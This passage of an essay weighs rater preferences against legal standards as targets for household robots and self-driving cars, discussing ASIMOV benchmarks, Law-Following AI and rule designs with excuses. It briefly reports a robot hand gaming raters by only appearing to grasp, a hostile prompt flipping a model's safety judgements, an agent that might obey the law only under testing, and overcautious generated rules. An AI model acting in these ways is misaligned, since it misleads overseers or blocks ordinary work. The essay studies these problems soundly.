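Usage restrictions won't remove the problem either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for a system that plans robots' tasks, tells users not to rely on the system for safety-critical work, including where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. A kitchen with a toddler in it could easily fit that description. Yet the company's launch announcement, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), talks about making robots useful in homes. The restriction may help Google in a dispute with a robot maker that ignores it, but an injured guest would never have agreed to it and could cite it as evidence that the robot maker knew of the danger.

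### Desirable, safe or lawful

Developers have trained robots on human comparisons of their behavior for years. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In a related experiment, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The raters were honest, but they could judge only what the video showed.

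Google DeepMind has tried to measure judgement about safety more directly. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first ASIMOV benchmark. AI models edited ordinary photographs of homes and offices to add hazards, such as a small child beside the robot, and then wrote good and bad instructions for each scene. Other questions came from American hospital reports of injuries and from science fiction. People labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the set used for grading.

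The labels record whether an instruction is desirable. Sermanet and colleagues chose "desirable" because it covers preferences as well as injury, and they accept that what is desirable varies between people. In one example, a school custodian mops a hallway and leaves without putting up a warning sign, which raters and jurors would probably both object to.

They also tested "constitutions", lists of rules in plain English that a model reads before it judges an instruction. An AI model wrote many of them by turning imagined accidents into rules, then looking for cases where a rule failed and amending that rule. The table shows agreement with the human labels, first in normal use and then when the model was given a hostile prompt to treat good as bad.

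| Constitution | Normal | Hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Generated, 128 rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |
| "Good person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two results for the 128 rules. In normal use, the rules improve on no constitution by about four points, and even that may overstate their benefit. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, so chance probably helped the best one, and they note that the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The 128 rules help far more against the hostile prompt, which makes sense because a specific rule leaves less room to reinterpret what "good" means.

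A constitution built around "most humans" scored 88.3% after one amendment, almost the same as one built around a "good person". The difference between the two matters in negligence law, but it hardly affects the scores, perhaps because few of the benchmark's questions involve a dangerous habit that most people share.

Rules can also be too restrictive. In a live demonstration, one constitution kept the model from approving a request to cut a banana, on the grounds that bananas are fragile. Another generated rule forbade touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit the rules for each setting, and don't propose a universal constitution.

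Raters for ASIMOV-2.0 answered narrower questions. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos, with five raters for each. For the written scenarios, raters picked the most likely injury, its severity, and whether a proposed action would eliminate, reduce, increase or not affect the risk. For the videos, they also marked the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. These questions are about safety and are much closer to what a court needs to know, but neither version had raters judge whether an action was lawful or met a duty of care.

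Jindal and colleagues also discarded items on which the raters disagreed too much. This makes the test cleaner but removes the kind of case that goes to a jury.

The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average, but the best score for judging an action's effect was about 74%. A further test of 164 images required models to respect a robot's physical limits, such as the weight it can lift. Before extra training, they broke those limits at least 38.6% of the time. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that newer models are better at following safety instructions and detecting people, and describes a humanoid that halts when someone comes near.

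The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026. According to Parada, it tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls this necessary but not enough, because a good score doesn't certify the whole robot or settle what it may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* likewise warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

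### A hot pan and a toddler

Suppose an owner tells a household robot to hurry to the table with a pan of hot oil while the dinner guests' two-year-old is sitting on the floor a metre from its path. *GuardianBench* (2026) tests instructions like this one, which are ordinary and become dangerous only because of the scene.

The owner wants dinner on the table and, if asked to rate the robot after every meal, would probably reward speed, since nearly every trip ends well. But the same owner would almost certainly want the robot to wait if someone pointed out the child, so the command is poor evidence of what the owner would prefer on reflection.

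A rater's answer depends on the question. A rater shown two videos that both end safely may prefer the one in which the robot walks faster. Under the first ASIMOV benchmark, the rater would surely call rushing past the child undesirable. Under the second, the rater would likely answer that the possible injury is a burn, that it would be severe, and that rushing increases the risk. Walking past slowly might count as reducing the risk, so a robot trained to reduce risk could do no more than slow down.

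Reasonable care requires comparing the robot's action with alternatives, such as leaving the pan at the back of the stove and asking an adult to pick up the child. If that takes 25 seconds, the delay costs about 14 cents at $20 an hour. If a serious burn is valued at $500,000, the robot should wait under the Hand formula unless the chance of a burn is below one in 3.6 million. Nobody knows the real chance, but it must be far higher with a toddler within reach of hot oil. Even a hundredfold error in the risk probably wouldn't change the answer here, whereas a tenfold change reversed it at the empty stop sign.

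*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a similar set of choices: proceed, proceed more cautiously, gather information, ask or refuse. It also recommends enforcing limits on force and speed outside the model, so that safety doesn't depend only on the model's judgement. Those limits would soften a collision, but a robot that stays within them can still spill oil from a pan. An emergency stop could make the spill worse, because the oil keeps moving when the pan stops. The robot therefore has to choose carefully before it picks up the pan.

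The owner might then reply, "Just go." Obeying would satisfy the owner, but the child's parents haven't accepted the risk, and the owner may not have seen the child. If the robot goes and the child gets burned, the owner may well be liable for giving the order. The manufacturer could also be liable for a design that let the robot obey, since it can easily foresee that people in a hurry will give such orders.

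## Choosing a target or combining the two

Hardly anyone argues for using rater preferences alone or the law alone, so the dispute is mostly about which should prevail when they conflict. Before releasing a household robot, for example, its developer has to decide whether an owner's instruction to "just go" can override reasonable care for someone else's child. Carmakers face the same decision when people would prefer that a car roll through a stop sign at an empty intersection.

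### The case for preferences

Legislators write rules for situations they expect. No traffic code has a rule for a mattress in the road, or for a driver who waves a robotaxi through out of turn. Raters can compare two clips of a vehicle handling either situation, even if nobody foresaw it.

Rater preferences also give finer feedback than a court. A jury decides only whether a driver took reasonable care. If a car has ten lawful and careful ways past a parked van, a court has no reason to rank them, but one of them may make the passenger sick. Training works better with a score that separates them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers rely far too heavily on preferences, but it accepts a single reward score in narrow settings where people know how to trade one value against another, such as time against comfort when planning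 a trip.

Preferences also capture local practice. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts on automated vehicles. One said that customs about who yields vary between regions and that cars should adapt to them. Another warned that uncomfortable passengers may grab the controls at a bad moment. Robotaxi passengers can't do that, but they can stop using the service. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars, so a passenger who switches from an irritating robotaxi to driving probably makes the roads more dangerous.

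### The case for legal standards

If an autonomous car breaks a cyclist's leg, she can sue, even if she was never asked to rate clips of driving. A judge who rules against her has to give reasons, and she can appeal, whereas she can't appeal against a reward model and may not be able to find out what it rewards. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that many leading reward models aren't public. They add that democratic lawmaking is, at least in principle, open to public scrutiny, while companies mostly write their own rules for AI systems.

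O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about legitimacy in *Law-Following AI*. They want AI agents to serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. In a republic, they argue, no other single source of values has as much legitimacy as the law, because a new law needs broad agreement, courts can check it, and there is a settled way to resolve disputes about its meaning. Values that a developer picks lack all three. Their example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after Google tried to make its pictures more varied. A company's idea of courteous driving is less divisive, but the company still chooses it for everyone else on the road.

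O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind software that can do any computer task as well as a human expert, and they worry most about governments using it. Applying their argument to cars goes beyond that, but it is a natural extension because every car on the road already has to follow a detailed public code.

Both papers leave room for preferences. O'Keefe and colleagues treat the law as a side constraint on serving the user, and Kolt and colleagues call it a lower bound that is necessary but not sufficient. Preferences still matter because a car can obey every rule and still drive jerkily, rudely and slowly.

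In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, a 2022 blog post by O'Keefe, a reader argued that the constraint is unnecessary because an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good in all circumstances. The reply was that AI needn't follow every law, but that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it. The reader's objection would be strong if "human preferences" meant the well-informed preferences of everyone affected. In practice, developers have ratings from the people who watched the clips, and 70 out of 100 of those people may like a rolling stop.

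Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, is more worried about the engineering than the legal theory, because an AI agent might follow the law during tests and stop when oversight weakens. With cars, the more immediate danger is a simpler failure. A car can pass every test for school buses and then fail to stop for a real one after a software update, as Waymo's did.

### Preferences as evidence of a standard

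Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two. They argue that raters mostly judge whether something is good of its kind, such as a helpful answer or a sensible lane change, rather than report what they personally want. On this view, ratings are evidence about a standard that suits the system's role, and the developer should aim at that standard. The people affected should negotiate the standard, which for self-driving cars includes following the rules of the road.

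This matters when the evidence is bad. The usual way of pooling raters' choices amounts to a Borda count, in which an option earns points according to how highly each voter ranks it. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of harm, they outvote those who do. Suppose 90 drivers rate a close pass of a cyclist at 8 out of 10 and 10 cyclists rate it at 2. The manoeuvre averages 7.4, a respectable score, even though it frightens the people it endangers.

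Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people most exposed to the harm, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The first suggestion is sensible and easy to carry out, since cyclists know more about close passes than other raters do. The second would stop nearly all traffic, because somebody will object to almost any car.

Their approach also doesn't settle what a vehicle should do at a stop sign. They list social, legal and moral norms together as possible standards, but the social norm among drivers is to roll through, while the legal norm is to stop. Legislatures have already done much of the negotiating over road rules, with cyclists and pedestrians among their voters, so the argument seems to support following the law wherever it is clear.

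Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, reached a related position from the other direction. In a 2015 chapter, he and Sarah Thornton discussed a car that meets an obstacle beside a double yellow line. They favoured treating breaking traffic law as a cost to keep low, and avoiding collisions as much closer to a fixed constraint. In 2022, Gerdes and other co-authors started from the duty of care that road users owe one another. A car normally meets this duty by obeying the traffic code. If someone else breaks the code and creates a danger, the car should try to avoid hitting them without endangering a third person who has done nothing wrong.

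The later version is easier to defend in court because it starts from the question a court would ask. But it depends heavily on who broke the rule. If a five-year-old runs into the road, the car may be able to save the child by scraping an oncoming car at low speed. The other driver has done nothing wrong, but most people would accept a dented door and a small risk of injury to avoid killing a child. A strict rule against endangering third parties would wrongly forbid this, while the Hand formula would probably allow it.

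### Objections to using the law

A developer needs a standard before the car goes on the road, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that tort law enforces reasonable care almost entirely after someone has been hurt. They also doubt that lawsuits are enough, since violations can be hard to detect and causation hard to prove. This is a real weakness of reasonable care as a training target, but it doesn't apply to the traffic code, which anyone can read in advance. Past cases also help, and Britain now plans to judge vehicles before it authorises them. Where these don't settle the question, the developer has to predict what a jury would say, perhaps with help from raters.

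The law also varies by place. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates for the law an AI system should follow, including that of the place where it operates, where its developer is, and where the people it affects are. Choosing among these is hard for a chatbot, but a car should nearly always follow the law of the place where it is driving, and its software can change rules at a border. Preferences also vary by place, but there is no published record of where they change.

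The objection that law lags behind technology is harder to answer. California's police had no way to ticket a driverless car for a moving violation until July 2026, years after such cars had begun carrying passengers. Kolt and colleagues accept that law is often reactive, but they see its ability to change as an advantage, because a system that follows the law gets a new target whenever the law changes. Several American states have let cyclists yield at stop signs, and a car that follows the traffic code would account for this as soon as the law took effect, while one that relies on a reward model trained on older clips would not.

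Laws can also be unjust. Kolt and colleagues warn that strict compliance is sometimes harmful, that the law itself excuses some violations, and that a world in which AI systems never resisted the law would have new problems. This concern is serious for an AI system working for a repressive government, but less so for a taxi at a stop sign, because few passengers want their taxi to break laws it considers unjust. A fleet that obeys an absurdly low speed limit at least makes the problem obvious, and its owner can lobby to change the limit. However, a company with thousands of cars may lobby harder for its passengers' time than for anyone else's safety.

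### A cyclist and a double yellow line

Suryana and colleagues showed their 18 experts a case in which the law and convenience conflict. An automated car taking someone to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane. That lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight.

Although asked what would happen, several experts also said what should happen. At least six thought the car should overtake, citing the traffic building up behind, the stress of being followed closely by a car, and the passenger's frustration. Only one, the specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, thought it should stay behind. Overall, the experts would accept breaking the law in some circumstances, but not compromising safety. Several predicted that if the car obeyed the law, a human would take over and overtake,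 so the human would break the law instead of the car.

The researchers found the eighteen experts through contacts and referrals, so the sample isn't representative, and those who said "should" did so unprompted. Their reasoning also has a problem, because the empty lane in the video is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Road agencies usually paint double yellow lines where drivers can't see far enough ahead to pass safely. One expert thought the pass would be legal in Britain under an exception for cyclists doing less than 10 miles an hour. But if the car had been doing 30, the cyclist was doing 15, and the exception wouldn't apply.

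One expert, whose answers resemble the court decisions in *Tedla* and *Robinson*, accepted safety but not custom as a reason for breaking a rule. This person would let a car match the speed of surrounding traffic, or cross the line, if strict obedience were more dangerous, but said that a car should follow the rules at roundabouts even where local drivers routinely ignore them.

### Writing the exceptions down

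To build that distinction into a car, somebody has to write the rules and their exceptions in a form software can use. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) did this for the British Highway Code's rules on junctions, using Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can convert into the logic programming language Prolog. Simulated cars then queried the program to check whether they could enter a junction.

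At a stop sign, drivers must stop behind the line and then wait for a safe gap. The first requirement converts easily into a condition on the car's position and speed, but the second requires someone to choose a number for what counts as safe. Rules containing "must" are generally backed by statute, while many others tell drivers that they "should" do something or "take extra care". Sartor and colleagues accept that such wording may need extra rules to supply the common sense that human drivers already have.

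Their system also uses software monitors to log every possible violation, and separate programs called validators to decide later whether each one deserves a penalty or falls under an exception. Courts follow the same order under negligence per se. A car, however, would need to check for an excuse before it moves, using sensor data that may be wrong. In the simulation, the sensor data was always correct.

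Even a rule without exceptions can be formalised in several ways. Chang and colleagues measure how badly a car crowds other vehicles by its worst moment, but they also tried adding up all the moments. Suppose the minimum gap is 1 metre and software checks it ten times a second. One car leaves a gap of half a metre for two checks, and another leaves 90 centimetres for 20 checks. The first car has the larger maximum shortfall, 0.5 metres against 0.1, but the second has the larger total, 2 metres against 1.

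### A stopped lorry and a solid line

Suppose a lorry has stopped in a car's lane for ten minutes to unload, beside a solid white centre line. The car can wait, or it can cross the line and pass. The pass takes up about 40 metres of road on the wrong side, including the room needed to pull out and back in. At 15 miles an hour that takes six seconds, during which an oncoming car doing 40 covers 107 metres. The passing car therefore needs to see about 147 metres of clear road. If L is the length of the manoeuvre, v the car's speed and u the speed of oncoming traffic, the distance it needs is

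D = L × (1 + u / v)

Whether the car should pass the lorry depends on the circumstances. On a straight road with 250 metres in view, it should pass. Just before a bend with only 90 metres in view, it should wait, because an oncoming car could reach it in under four seconds. If the lorry is the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, the car should also wait, even if the other lane is clear.

The Highway Code's exception for stationary vehicles covers passing the parked lorry. Many American states have a similar exception for obstructions, which requires the driver to give way to oncoming traffic. A court would be unlikely to extend either exception to a queue at a red light.

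Here are some invented ratings out of 10, before any deduction for crossing the line. Raters score the pass before the bend as highly as the one on the straight road, because nothing came round the bend in the clip they saw.

| Situation | Wait | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 3 | 9 |
| Blind bend | 3 | 9 |
| Queue at a red light | 9 | 2 |

The simplest design subtracts a penalty for breaking the law. If r is the rating, and V is 1 when the car crosses the line and 0 otherwise, the car picks the option with the highest value of

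r − λ × V

If λ, the size of Waymo's deduction for illegality, is 2, passing scores 7 and waiting scores 3 on both the straight road and the bend. The car therefore passes on both, and eventually meets someone coming the other way on the bend. If λ is 7, passing scores 2 and the car waits on both. No value of λ makes the car pass on the straight road and wait on the bend, because the ratings are the same in the two situations. The developer could make the penalty depend on how far the car can see, but that would mean writing a test of reasonable care into the penalty.

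Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, show how weak such a penalty can be. They scored ways of handling a slow cyclist beside a double yellow line, giving equal weight to a policymaker who wants compliance, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants room and doesn't want a car close behind for long. Overtaking with a small gap scored highest, and staying lawfully behind scored lowest.

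The formula for compliance helps to explain this. At each moment a car scores 1 if it is on the correct side and e^(−0.2d) if it is d metres over, so a car that spends five seconds of a 20-second drive two metres over scores 0.67 for those seconds and averages 0.92. The policymaker has a third of the weight, so breaking the law lowers the car's overall score by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A further term lowers the score if the weights are uneven, but it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same amount and so can't change which one scores highest. The method therefore reduces the law to the wishes of one stakeholder in three, although it is meant for evaluating trajectories, not for driving a car, and the ranking changes with the weights.

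A hard constraint makes the law binding. The car picks the option with the highest r among those where V is 0, so it waits in all three situations. Waiting is right at the bend and with the queue, but on the straight road the car sits behind the lorry for ten minutes with 250 metres of empty road in view. This is partly the engineer's fault, for encoding the line but leaving out the exception.

Other failures are harder to fix. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo that swerved left, almost into oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell in front of it. If every safe option breaks a rule, a hard constraint rules out all of them. A hard constraint can also permit careless driving that breaks no encoded rule. If the lorry leaves 2.2 metres inside the line, a 1.9-metre-wide car can squeeze through with 15 centimetres on each side, even if the lorry driver is about to open the door.

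A priority order, as in a rulebook, always produces an answer. To compare failures, Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and the car's error is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. If avoiding collisions comes first, keeping to the correct side second and making progress third, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so breaking one rule is always worse than breaking all the lower ones together. Waiting breaks only the progress rule, for an error of 1, and passing breaks only the correct-side rule, for an error of 2, so the car waits in all three situations.

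If the developer swaps the last two rules, waiting has an error of 2 and passing has an error of 1. The car now passes on the straight road, but it also passes at the bend, where it can't yet see anyone it might hit, and it overtakes the queue at the red light. Ranking the options by collision probability doesn't help, because even a one-in-ten-million chance would then outrank any delay, and the car would never pass.

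The fourth design adds recognised excuses to the constraint. The car picks the option with the highest r among those that satisfy

risk ≤ ε, and either V = 0 or E = 1

Here ε is the greatest risk a careful driver would accept, and E is 1 if a recognised excuse applies. For the lorry, the excuse requires that the vehicle ahead is parked and not queuing, that the car can see at least D metres of clear road, and that nobody is coming. On the straight road, the car can see 250 metres and D is 147, so passing is allowed, and it is chosen because its rating of 9 is higher than the alternative's 3. The excuse doesn't apply at the bend, where the car can see only 90 metres, or at the red light, where the lorry isn't parked. The limit on risk also rules out squeezing past the lorry's door.

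| Design | Straight road | Blind bend | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Pass | Wait | Wait |
| Penalty of 2 | Pass | Pass (wrong) | Wait |
| Penalty of 7 | Wait (wrong) | Wait | Wait |
| Hard constraint without exceptions | Wait (wrong) | Wait | Wait |
| Priority order, correct side above progress | Wait (wrong) | Wait | Wait |
| Priority order, progress above correct side | Pass | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |
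| Constraint with excuses | Pass | Wait | Wait |

Preferences still determine much of the car's behaviour in the fourth design. The exception permits the car to pass but doesn't require it to, and ratings determine whether it passes, whether it leaves a gap of 1 metre or 1.5 metres, and how quickly it pulls back in.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the excuse was written with this lorry in mind. A developer could add the same conditions to a penalty or a priority order and get the same answers. The advantage of the fourth design is clearer in situations for which nobody wrote conditions, where it errs towards obeying the law and a high rating can't justify a violation.

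It can still fail. If the software misclassifies one queue in 50 as a parked lorry, the car will overtake that queue. The 147 metres is also based on oncoming drivers doing 40 miles an hour. If one of them is doing 60, the car needs 200 metres, and a careful driver allows for people who speed.

An incomplete list of excuses can also leave the car stuck. If the list mentions stopped vehicles but not fallen branches, the car will wait behind a branch until someone clears it. A general excuse for emergencies and obstructions would help, but the software would then have to judge what counts as one, and that open-ended judgment is hard to write down. A robotaxi can ask a remote worker instead. At the bend, it can also edge out slowly until it sees further, as a human driver would.

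The list of excuses can also grow too long. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that moved into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, apparently for its passenger's comfort. If engineers add comfort to the list, and then whatever most drivers do, the car will soon roll through empty junctions again. The excuses should therefore come from statutes and from decisions like *Tedla*, and ratings shouldn't extend them. The forum for developers and regulators that the Law Commissions suggested could maintain the list and publish it, so that cyclists and other drivers would know when to expect a driverless car on their side of the line.
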